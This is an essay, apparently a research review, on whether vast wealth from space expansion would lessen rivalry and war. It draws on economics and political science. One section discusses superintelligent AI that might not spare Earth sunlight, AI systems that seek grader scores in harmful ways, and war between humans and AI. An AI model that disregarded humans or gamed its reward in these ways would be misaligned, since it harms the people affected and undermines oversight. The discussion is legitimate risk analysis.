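Under the agreement, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives up, so that dollar buys ten billion dollars' worth of the shared good. That is enough to persuade someone who values a dollar spent on themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would get nothing.

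This is encouraging for cooperation, because people who plan to spend nearly everything on the same thing have little reason to fight over who owns it. But the gain from pooling money depends on how many people join. Two rival powers could only double what each gets for its money, so pooling would make sense only if both valued the shared good at least half as much as their own projects. An agreement might also unite people within countries while leaving the countries opposed. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. That person would rather pool money with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide.

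People would also be tempted to let others fund the shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If only 90% have to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't. Forethought worries that people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. It concludes that governments with the power to tax are currently the best solution, which leaves open what rival governments should do.

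Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, a solution that needs no government. If the universe contains huge numbers of distant people who reason in similar ways, one person's decision to fund the shared good is evidence that the others will fund it too. Someone who keeps their money should expect the others to do the same, so they can't count on the others to fund the good for them. This argument could persuade even a dictator who owned everything on Earth, but only if they accepted a disputed theory of rational choice.

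The results also depend on the shape of people's preferences. Today, people tend to give a fairly fixed fraction of their income to good causes and rarely change it when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If they kept doing this, Forethought's agreement would not increase their spending on shared goods.

### Sharing because it is cheap

All of these deals require each party to have something the other wants. If one party were so powerful that it needed nothing from the rest, the others would have to rely on its generosity. The argument from epsilon-magnanimity was that, in a rich world, even slight generosity would give them a lot. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development go further and say that AI systems much more capable than humans would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big.

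Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to this claim. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by a little under half a billionth. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault then owned $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77, yet he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could, but Yudkowsky argues that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

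Humans might not be able to earn their sunlight by working for a superintelligence. Economists since David Ricardo have taught that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the weaker side may still earn too little to live on. When cars replaced horses, the horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence would let humans keep their sunlight in exchange for work only if humans could use it to make something more valuable than the superintelligence could.

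The size of the solar system may matter even less than this suggests. An owner with logarithmic utility loses less by sparing Earth as its wealth grows, so a very rich one would need only very slight concern for humans. If the owner's values are linear, the sunlight it gives up matters just as much to it whether it owns one star or a trillion, so its concern for humans would have to outweigh the same loss however rich it became. Yudkowsky also notes that an AI that wanted to keep humans alive would not need a large solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone now alive needs roughly 800 billion watts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

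Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept this argument but question its premise that superintelligences would not care about humans at all. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, agreed that superintelligences with no concern for humans would not spare them any sunlight. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarises the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks it fairly plausible that AI would be at least somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because humans treat chickens badly. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right values altogether.

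A commenter in the discussion about 'nice' AIs argued that very small amounts of caring are especially likely to disappear if AI systems keep building their successors while competing with one another. Haste could also make kindness harder. Another commenter, replying to Soares's post, thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger to Earth than a shell of solar collectors. An AI that could take its time might avoid such damage with little sacrifice, while one racing against rivals might not be able to accept the delay.

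The AI itself might also have satiable wants. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some AI systems may want things that cost their developers almost nothing, such as a high score from whatever grades their work. Developers could provide the score, giving the AI less reason to seek it in harmful ways. The proposal does not extend to AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Yudkowsky is doubtful about contented AI because companies make more money from systems that keep working on hard problems. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work.

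Human winners are a more hopeful case, because most people care at least a little whether others live or die. But a gift small enough for the winner to barely miss would still be much less than most rivals want. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output, while a defeated rival would need half of it to have an equal share.

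## How much people and states care about rank

In the example of two parties dividing a thousandfold expansion, adding rank raised the risk of conflict a grabber would accept from 8% to 29%. But that calculation assumed that people care as much about being ahead as about having more. Economists have tried to measure how much people care about being ahead, and political scientists have tried to find out how often countries go to war over their standing.

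### Choosing between two worlds

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A dollar would buy the same amount in both. About half chose the first, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others.

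The answers depended a lot on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that collects such results, notes that people cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least in holiday time. In a second survey, in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the goods where rank mattered least to people. So most people care more about being safe than about being safer than their neighbours. Countries may also care more about being safe, but the security dilemma can stop them from achieving it.

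The income question gives a rough figure for the weight of rank. In the earlier formula, a person would be indifferent between Solnick and Hemenway's two worlds if the rank term counted exactly half as much as the person's own holdings. Since the respondents split about evenly, that is roughly the typical weight. At that weight, the party in the thousandfold example would accept a 20% risk of conflict to take 90%. The total would have to grow about 400 million-fold to bring the acceptable risk back down to 8%. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output would be a far larger expansion. With rank at full weight, the necessary growth was 160 trillion-fold, so abundance can outweigh a moderate concern for rank much more easily than a strong one.

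Surveys elsewhere also found that people care about both how much they have and how they rank. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reports a survey that gave students in Costa Rica similar choices. As expected, rank mattered more for cars and houses than for holidays and insurance, but it mattered for all four, and the students also cared about how good their own car and house were. Carlsson, Johansson‐Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that they cared strongly about rank in income and cars, much less in car safety, and possibly not at all in leisure. The Swedish result fits Frank's theory of spending races better than the Costa Rican one does, because the theory requires people to care less about rank in leisure than in houses.

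These respondents were giving up an imaginary $50,000, and some may not have believed that prices would stay the same in a town where everyone else earned $200,000. They may also have wanted a smaller lead over others than the question suggests. The University of Vermont summarised later research by Solnick as showing that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". A rival who wants only that doesn't need 90% of the resources, but two rivals who both want to be ahead of each other still can't both succeed.

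### Neighbours' pay and Norway's tax records

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used two rounds of a national survey to compare the actual incomes and reported happiness of about 10,000 Americans with average earnings in their local areas. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more, and the effect was stronger for those who socialised more with neighbours. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness roughly as much as an equal fall in a person's own income.

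Taken literally, that last result seriously weakens the argument from abundance. If everyone's income rose together, everyone else's rise would cancel the benefit of a person's own. A party with such preferences would gain nothing from an even split of the cosmic endowment. It would also accept almost any risk of conflict for a chance to get ahead, provided the conflict would leave both sides equal. But people choose where to live, and areas with high earnings differ from others in many ways, so the result may partly reflect those differences. Luttmer checked for this by following the same people over time, which helps but can't remove every difference.

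Ricardo Perez-Truglia's *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020) provides a cleaner test. Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so Norwegians could quickly look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. In surveys from 1985 to 2013, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people widened by 29% after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Seeing where they stood affected how people felt, even without a change in their own or anyone else's income.

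Richer Norwegians were already happier before anyone could look up their tax records, so the Norwegian result doesn't show that all the benefit of income comes from rank, but it does suggest that the visibility of wealth matters. A country might find it easier to live with a rival's wealth if it couldn't see that wealth, but thousands of solar collectors around another star would be hard to hide.

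Rank can affect what people do as well as how they feel. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes who earned less than the average player performed worse as the gap grew. The effect was stronger in high-performing teams and among players who were better integrated. Top athletes are often very well paid by ordinary standards, so this suggests that rank can still matter to people who already have a lot. The study doesn't show that resentment over rank would lead a general to start a war.

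### If only rank mattered

If people cared only about rank, economic growth would not raise average happiness, because it can't raise everyone's position. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported a similar pattern in the United States. Richer people were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness had not clearly risen between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes had. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox and have argued about it ever since.

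Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and found no income beyond which the benefit stopped. Satisfaction rose about as steeply with income between countries as it did within them. If rank within a country explained most of the benefit of income, satisfaction would hardly have risen from poor countries to rich ones. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries' economies grew, though the United States was an exception.

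Easterlin replied that this last result confused short-term changes with long-term ones. Happiness moves with income over a few years because it falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. In *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010), he and his colleagues found that over ten years or more, countries that grew faster did not become happier faster. China was their most striking case. A 2012 follow-up found that life satisfaction there fell during the 1990s and then partly recovered, with no overall gain by 2010, although average consumption had at least quadrupled. But Easterlin's team attributed much of this to rising unemployment and the loss of the old safety net, which are not about rank.

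Even if the paradox is real, rank is only one possible explanation. People may get used to a higher standard of living. This would also stop growth from making them happier, but would give them no reason to keep anyone else poor.

Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik question whether people use the happiness scale the same way over time. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), they used old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives some years earlier. Suppose people rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average in one survey. Five years later, they rate their present lives at 6 again, but rate their lives five years earlier at 5. The average hasn't moved, yet people think their lives have improved, so they are probably using the numbers differently. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik found that American wellbeing had risen substantially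 between the 1950s and the early 2000s, along with national income.

The correction relies on people's memories, and they may remember the past as worse than it was. But the correction and the comparisons between countries together make it hard to believe that only rank matters. Most people seem to gain something from being richer even when everyone else is richer too. They also seem to mind being behind quite a lot, and the evidence for this from Norway is better than anything in the surveys about imaginary worlds.

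### The motives for war since 1648

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tried to find out how much states care about rank by studying why they start wars, since countries have no feelings for a happiness survey to measure. *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (Lebow 2013) covers 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or countries trying to become great powers, and codes the motives of the states that started them. The percentages here are shares of those 94 wars, and they add up to more than 100 because a war can have more than one motive.

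| Motive of the state that started the war | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 9% |

On this count, glory ranks well ahead of distrust among Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, and gain comes last. Lebow explains the result with Plato and Aristotle's idea that people have a drive for self-esteem separate from their appetites. People who identify with a country feel better about themselves when it wins.

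If Lebow is right, abundance could remove only a small part of the problem, because only eight of his 94 wars were fought for material interest. But most of those eight took place in the eighteenth century, and his explanation for their decline supports Zubrin's argument about beliefs. European governments used to think that the world's wealth was fixed, so one country could get richer only at another's expense. Lebow argues that wars for wealth nearly ended once leaders learned from Adam Smith and later economists that trade and machinery could create more of it. Beliefs about scarcity therefore seem to have mattered, but countries still fight a couple of centuries after leaders began to learn this.

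The figures are less certain than they look. Reviewing *Why Nations Fight*, the 2010 book that presents the data, a critic in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* doubts that anyone can use secondary sources to establish the motives of leaders who died centuries ago. The reviewer also questions Lebow's decision not to test for statistical significance. Lebow argued that he didn't need to because he had included every relevant war, but the figures would still be wrong if he misjudged the motives. A king who tried to dominate Europe might have wanted glory, or might have feared what would happen if someone else dominated it first.

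The table also covers only the side that started each war. Lebow notes that security was a primary concern of every state that was attacked. A war can therefore begin because one ruler wants glory and continue because the states under attack are afraid, and counting it under "standing" leaves out that fear.

*Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) examines 88 wars and armed interventions since 1945. Lebow reports in the introduction that very few had an identifiable economic motive, and even fewer were fought mainly for economic reasons. In his view, the great powers were the first to learn that war is bad for business but have been among the last to learn that it no longer brings status. He calls the United States the greatest offender, followed by Russia.

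### Countries with less status than they expect

Jonathan Renshon took a more statistical approach, which doesn't require inferring the motives of past rulers. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), he argues that countries become dangerous when they get less recognition than they think they deserve. To test this, he needed to measure both the status each country had and the status it expected.

Renshon used diplomats to measure the first. Governments can't treat every country as equally important, so an embassy is a sign of respect. Older studies counted how many diplomats each country received, but Renshon's measure also takes account of who sent them. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) points out that a British diplomat was a better sign of status in 1817 than a Swedish one.

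For the second, he assumed that countries look at how much recognition their peers get for a given amount of power, and expect the same. A country that is third in its group in power but only eighth in recognition, for example, has a status deficit. Renshon used an algorithm to sort countries into groups of peers, since Belize probably doesn't compare itself with China.

Renshon's article *Status Deficits and War* (2016) reports that countries with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Deficits within a country's own group were especially important. Countries that started conflicts, and countries that won them, gained status over the following five and ten years, so fighting seems to have worked. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Renshon's book, says he also found that status-seeking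 countries choose weaker targets from within their own group so that they can do better than others expect.

This conflicts with Lebow's claim that successful wars no longer bring status. Both could be right if the rules for gaining status changed after 1945, as Lebow believes. A measure based on embassies might also miss the change, since governments may send more diplomats to a country because they fear it rather than admire it.

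A more basic difficulty is that Renshon's measure partly reflects power. A country has a status deficit if it is powerful for the amount of recognition it gets, and powerful countries may start more conflicts simply because they can. Robert Trager, a roundtable contributor, wonders whether this overlap explains some of Renshon's findings about which countries attack which others. Dafoe and colleagues say that earlier attempts to link status deficits to war gave inconsistent results. They add that researchers still need to show that countries' expectations follow their material power, which may be less true now than in the nineteenth century.

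If Renshon is right, fast growth creates a danger of its own, because a country can build factories faster than it can get other countries to defer to it. In the example of runaway growth based on Davidson's analysis, country A's share of world output rose from 60% to 93% in 16 years. Its leaders might well feel that treaties, votes and council seats had not kept up with its growth, and Renshon's results suggest that this would make them more willing to fight over it. Slower growth, even to the same final level, would give everyone more time to adjust.

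### Telling status from safety

On 24 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if they failed to protect Serbia, Russia would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as a concern about status. Jack Levy and a co-author argued that the Russians mainly feared losing their reputation for standing firm, which would weaken their influence in the Balkans and upset the balance of power. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote a lot about Austria dominating the region and little about honour.

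Dafoe and colleagues try to separate reputation from status. A reputation is a belief about how someone will behave, based on what they have done before. Status is a position in a group that determines who defers to whom. The two are easy to confuse because each helps to produce the other, and because leaders have reasons to misrepresent their motives. A country that others defer to is also safer and gets better deals, so even a leader who cares nothing for glory has a reason to want status. Dafoe and colleagues think the argument over whether leaders value status for its own sake or for what it brings is "largely futile", because the two motives are so hard to separate. Even a country that gives up money or safety for honour may be acting sensibly, because others may then be more likely to leave it alone.

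That may be true of history, but the distinction matters a great deal in a world of abundance. Strong defences and plentiful resources would leave leaders with much less use for status if they want it mostly because it keeps them safe and prosperous, but wouldn't make them want it less if they value it for its own sake. We can't tell very well from history which motive is stronger, because no great power has ever been both rich enough and safe enough to show it.

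Some kinds of status are also easier to share. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish a place in a ranking from membership of a group. One country can move up a ranking only if another moves down, but admitting one more member to a large club takes very little away from the existing members. A country that wanted to be one of the great space powers, rather than the greatest, could achieve that without taking the status from another country.

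A list of wars like Lebow's also has a selection problem. It can suggest what the wars were about, but not how often leaders who cared about status stayed at peace. Levy gives the example of Germany, which built a large navy before the First World War, in Renshon's view largely for status. In 1911 and 1912 Germany gave up the expensive naval race with Britain and moved the money to its army. Levy suggests that Germany was a great power that proved unwilling to fight for status. War came two years later, but a list of wars would still leave out this retreat.

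One way to avoid these problems is to compare leaders who probably cared about honour to different degrees. Dafoe and colleagues describe a study of American presidents by Dafoe and Devin Caughey, which compared those from the South, where a "culture of honor" was strong, with the rest. The evidence fitted their prediction that leaders who care more about their reputation for resolve use force more often, have longer disputes and win more of them. The sample is small, and Southern presidents differ from others in more than their sense of honour, but the comparison doesn't depend on what presidents said about their motives.

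### Rivals who already have everything

All of this evidence comes from people and countries that were still short of something. It leaves open whether rulers who had more than they could use would care less about rank, or whether rank would be the only thing left for them to care about.

A few findings suggest that wealth doesn't stop people from caring about rank. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found no significant effect of income on how often people chose to be ahead, although none of its respondents was nearly as rich as someone who owned a star would be. Coming first doesn't seem to satisfy countries much either. *The Past and Future of War* observes that many leading powers were discontented with their status even when everyone recognised their lead, and gives France under Louis XIV and Napoleon as examples. This also counts against Wohlforth's hope that a clear ranking keeps the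 peace, since the country at the top may still seek complete dominance.

Leaders may also never work out the risk thresholds in the two-party example. Lebow finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945. Leaders often ignored information they needed and already had, and many had no plan for what to do if the first attack failed. Since 1648, countries that started wars have won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. A ruler who is sure of winning will not be deterred by an 8% or even an 80% risk of conflict, so raising the stakes a thousandfold helps only if the ruler believes that losing is possible.

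The more hopeful evidence is about what earns status and has little to do with resources. Lebow points out that Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries now claim standing for their prosperity and for using it to help their own citizens and poorer countries. He also thinks the United States and Britain lost standing by invading Iraq in 2003 without United Nations approval, even though they defeated the Iraqi army within weeks. If other countries reliably despised conquerors, a ruler who wanted their admiration would have a reason to leave a rival's half of the galaxy alone, though this would not restrain a ruler who preferred to be feared.

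## Whether a larger prize brings more fighting or less

A ruler who doesn't want to be admired might still leave a rival's half of the galaxy alone if the losses from taking it would outweigh the gains. Greater resources make victory more valuable, but they can also make war more destructive and give people better alternatives to fighting.

### When the rivals can't make a deal

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model of a contest over a prize. Two rivals compete for something worth V to each of them. Each decides how much to spend on the contest, and neither gets the money back. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so one that spends twice as much as the other wins two times out of three. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first can expect

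V × x / (x + y) − x

It should keep spending until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so x can replace y. The condition becomes V / 4x = 1, or x = V/4. Each rival spends a quarter of the prize, so together they waste half of it. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent only a penny.

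A prize a thousand times larger therefore produces a thousand times as much waste. The rivals still gain from a larger prize, since each keeps a quarter of it on average, but the share wasted does not fall. That share rises with the number of rivals, and ten equal rivals would together waste 90% of the prize.

This result assumes that the rivals are indifferent to risk and can afford to spend so much. Two countries that own one unit of wealth each can't spend 250 units each to win a prize of 1,000. If they have to buy their weapons before they get the prize, the most they can waste is the two units they own, or 0.2% of the prize. In the same model, countries with logarithmic utility would each spend 22% of their wealth competing for a prize of 1 and 81% competing for a prize of 1,000. So the larger prize brings much more fighting relative to what they own today, but very little relative to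 the prize itself. Their current wealth would not limit them for long in space if they could build their next fleets from the asteroids they had already taken.

### Dividing the prize instead

The rivals in Tullock's model cannot share the prize peacefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries that can negotiate ever fight. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division a war would have produced and avoid the losses of fighting.

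Suppose A would win a war with probability p and the winner would take the whole prize, V. The war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. A can expect pV − a from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a/V. B can expect (1 − p)V − b, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is smaller than p + b/V. Both therefore prefer every split that gives A a share between

p − a/V and p + b/V

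Fearon gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. The war is worth $30 to each on average, so both are better off with any split that leaves each of them more than $30.

The gap between the two limits is (a + b)/V, so the effect of a larger prize depends on how the costs of war change as the prize grows.

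| | Range of peaceful splits, prize of 1 | Range of peaceful splits, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| War costs a total of 0.2, whatever the prize | 20 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| War costs a total of 20% of the prize | 20 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

In this model, there is always some split that both sides prefer to war, so a large prize alone never causes one. But when the range of such splits is narrow, the two sides can easily miss it. Suppose A thinks it would win 55% of the time, while B thinks A would win only 50%. Despite this 5-point disagreement, some splits still satisfy both sides when the range is 20 points wide, but none do when it is 0.02 points wide. Given how often Lebow found leaders miscalculating, they seem unlikely to agree on their odds to within 0.02 points.

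In Drexler's example, by contrast, the range widens as the prize grows, because the parties lose the whole expansion if they fight. If a conflict would leave each party with 0.5, both prefer peace at any split between 33% and 67% when the total is 1.5, and at any split between 0.05% and 99.95% when the total is 1,000. Optimists and pessimists about abundance could therefore agree on the algebra and still disagree about how much a war over space would destroy. A war that killed billions of people on Earth would be a huge loss, but that loss would not double if the number of stars at stake doubled. A war fought by machines in a distant galaxy might do almost no harm to the people at home, and on this model such a war would be among the easiest to start.

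Risk aversion also makes a deal easier to reach. Fearon points out that two risk-averse sides will prefer some peaceful splits to war even if war does no damage. In the earlier coin toss for 1,024 stars, the loser kept one. An owner with logarithmic utility values that toss the same as 32 stars for certain, so either side would accept anything over about 3% of the total. With a trillion stars at stake, the toss is worth only about a million stars, and either side would accept about a millionth of the total. For these owners, a larger prize makes a deal much easier to find. Owners with linear values are not risk-averse, so only the damage from war gives them a reason not to fight.

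Fearon thinks most leaders dislike this kind of gamble, because they usually want to keep their territory and power. He compares a leader who likes it to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example. But his argument is about leaders who could lose everything. A leader who could lose distant galaxies but not their home might be much less cautious.

### Why bargains fail

If there is always a better deal than war, something must stop countries from finding it or keeping it. Fearon identifies three possible reasons.

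One cause of fighting is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. They could avoid this by sharing what they know, but a country that admits to being weak will get a worse deal. A larger prize increases the reward for bluffing. A very wide range of acceptable splits also encourages bluffing, because a party that would settle for 3% has a lot to gain by pretending it would fight for anything less than 60%.

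Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to humans and AI systems of roughly equal power that have to divide resources. He thinks the two sides would be especially likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same information. The first two difficulties would also affect human rivals in space, where nobody has ever fought a war. Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities as one remedy, and rival space powers could presumably benefit from inspecting each other's launch sites.

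Another reason is the commitment problem, which Fearon thinks explains why a declining country might attack a rising one. The rising country would promise concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but nobody could hold it to them once it was strong. Any treaty dividing space would face the same problem.

The remaining reason is that some things can't be divided. Fearon finds this the least convincing, because countries can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. But the immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates take turns. Abundance should help, because very rich countries have more to offer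 in exchange for something they can't share, but offering money can backfire when people consider the thing sacred.

### What fighters give up

So far each side has been a single decision-maker. But people have to do the fighting, and they may be less willing to join an army or a gang if they can earn a good living in peace. Yet greater wealth also gives armies and gangs more to steal. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) shows which effect should be larger.

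In their model, workers choose between a job and a life of taking things from others. The economy has one industry that relies heavily on labour and another that relies heavily on capital, such as machinery. People keep switching until both ways of life pay equally well. If there are N workers, F of them become fighters, and those fighters manage to steal a share S of everything the economy produces, the condition simplifies to

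S / F = w / (K + wN)

where w is the wage and K is the total income of the owners of capital. The left side is the share that each fighter steals. It falls as more people join in, because they get in each other's way. The right side is one worker's wage compared with what the whole economy would earn if nobody fought.

The figures below are invented. There are 100 workers, and the share that fighters can steal is 2% times the square root of their number, so 16 fighters can steal 8%.

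| | Income from capital | Wage | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 16 |
| Income from capital doubles | 200 | 1 | 36 |
| Wages double | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| Both rise a thousandfold | 100,000 | 1,000 | 16 |

The last row is the most relevant to astronomical wealth. If everyone's income rises a thousandfold, people who fight can steal a thousand times more but also give up a thousand times more in wages, so the amount of fighting stays the same. Growth reduces fighting only if wages rise faster than the wealth that people can steal. If income from capital quadrupled while wages stayed at 1, all 100 workers would be willing to fight. Dal Bó and Dal Bó find that a boom in the capital-intensive industry can lower wages, and that the extra conflict can leave everyone worse off than before the boom.

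This looks bad for a highly automated future, because Bostrom and colleagues expect machines to shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that subsidising wages would reduce conflict but handing out money would not, since people would receive the money whether they worked or fought. A basic income therefore would not solve the problem within the model. But the model leaves out that a government might be able to cut off payments to rebels, and that comfortable people may be less willing to risk their lives.

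However, the result holds only if fighting depends more on labour than the rest of the economy does. If robots do the fighting as well as the work, wages don't matter. Sending a robot to war then means giving up whatever it could have built in the meantime, and the value of that would rise along with everything else.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

To test whether real fighters respond this way, researchers need changes in wealth that the fighting did not cause. World commodity prices are useful because a skirmish in one district does not affect them. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a draft of an article published in 2013, Dube and Vargas (2008) studied about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during the civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They compared places that produced a lot of a commodity with places that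 produced little or none as its world price changed.

Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow. When its price fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, the average coffee-growing municipality had 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties than it would have had if it grew no coffee. Wages also fell in these areas, which fits the idea that armed groups could recruit more cheaply. Satellite images showed no extra planting of coca, the raw material for cocaine, in the coffee regions, so a switch to coca doesn't seem to explain the violence.

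Producing oil takes a lot of equipment and few workers. When the price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 13% in the average municipality that produced oil, and by 27% in those it passed through on its way to market. Thieves had drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it "the flute". Armed groups also took money from local governments, whose revenues rose with the price of oil. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group more than half of their budgets.

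Dube and Vargas found the same contrast for other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to coffee or oil.

### Other countries

Evidence from one country's civil war can't settle the question, and the results of some international studies differed. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) found more than 350 quantitative studies of commodities and civil conflict and combined the results of the 46 with the strongest designs. On average, changes in commodity prices had no effect on conflict, but the effect differed between commodities. The table gives the effect on conflict, in standard deviations, of a one-standard-deviation rise in price.

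| Commodity | Effect of a higher price on conflict |
|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand, such as river diamonds | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | No clear effect |

These numbers look tiny, partly because violence varies so much for other reasons. But the figure for farm products implies that a 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. The farm estimate is less secure than the one for oil. When Blair and colleagues used a method that lets the true effect differ from place to place, the estimated effect of farm prices fell by more than half and could have been due to chance.

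Some of the exceptions support the theory. Higher banana prices made conflict worse only where the bananas grew on large plantations rather than small farms. Digging diamonds by hand takes many workers, so a higher price should keep those workers out of armed groups. But the stones are also easy to steal and carry away, and the effect of theft seems slightly stronger. Commercial mines are hard for rebels to run without engineers and heavy transport, which may explain why higher prices do not lead them to fight over these mines. This is a guess, because only four estimates cover commercial mines.

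In the most prominent contrary result, Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found in 2014 that price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Their index of each country's price shocks gave commodities more weight as their share of exports grew. Ciccone objects that such an index reflects changes in export quantities as well as prices, and that political trouble can disrupt exports before a war breaks out. When he kept the weights fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices made a civil war about 30% less likely to begin. The effect was stronger in sub-Saharan Africa, where a 2004 study by Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, cited by Dal Bó and Dal Bó, had already linked setbacks in farming to conflict.

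Ciccone's correction is persuasive, and together these studies make a fairly good case that the kind of wealth matters more than the amount. They are less helpful about a world in which everyone becomes rich. The price studies compare violence in places that gain more with violence in places that gain less, and they deliberately remove any effect common to all places. The price changes are also small compared with a thousandfold expansion. And nearly all this research is about civil wars in fairly poor countries, where the fighters may be farmhands who have lost their jobs, while the leaders of a space power would have other reasons to fight.

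### Oil on land and oil at sea

Wealth can also change who is able to fight. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) separated onshore from offshore oil in 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. Both need a lot of capital and few workers, so the argument about wages can't explain a difference between them. Rebels can attack an onshore well or tap its pipeline, but they can rarely reach an offshore platform, and nearly all the revenue from offshore oil goes to the government.

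One study found that a rise of one standard deviation in the oil price increases the chance that conflict escalates in Iraq, a large onshore producer, by 3 percentage points, or 28% of the usual risk. In Azerbaijan, a large offshore producer, the same rise reduces the chance by 1.6 points, or 39%. Higher prices make escalation more likely when more than about 38% of a country's oil comes from land.

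Andersen and colleagues explain this with a version of Tullock's contest in which oil is both the prize and a source of money for weapons. When most of the oil is at sea, a higher oil price strengthens the government so much that the rebels fight less. When most of it is on land, a higher price strengthens the rebels, and they fight more. In between, the rebels become weaker relative to the government but still fight harder, because winning is worth more. Andersen and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Berman and co-authors, which found that when rebels take over the revenue from mines, conflict spreads to other parts of the country. This is probably because the rebels can then afford larger campaigns.

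Offshore oil can bring peace by financing one side's victory rather than by making people content. Angola's government borrowed against its future offshore revenue, bought weapons and in 1999 launched an offensive that destroyed the rebel movement UNITA as a conventional army. This helped to end a civil war that had begun in 1975. The example is encouraging for a government that wants to be safe from rebels, but alarming for anyone whose rival is about to control most of the solar system.

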